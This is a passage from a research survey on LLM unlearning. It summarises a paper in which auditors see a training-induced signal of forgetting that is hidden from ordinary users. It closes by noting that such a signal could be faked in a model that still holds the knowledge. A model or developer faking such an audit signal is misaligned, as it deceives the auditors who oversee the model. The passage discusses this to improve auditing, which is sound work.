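of the flagged records are really deleted ones.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tries to reduce the leak by giving auditors and the public different views of the model. After unlearning, further training widens the difference between forgotten and retained examples, making it clear to an auditor who compares the model with the original. A second component hides that difference from ordinary users. The paper reports a nearly ideal signal for the auditor and little leakage to the public. But a developer could in principle train the same signal into a model that still holds the knowledge, so an auditor would have to check the signal against recovery attacks before relying on it.
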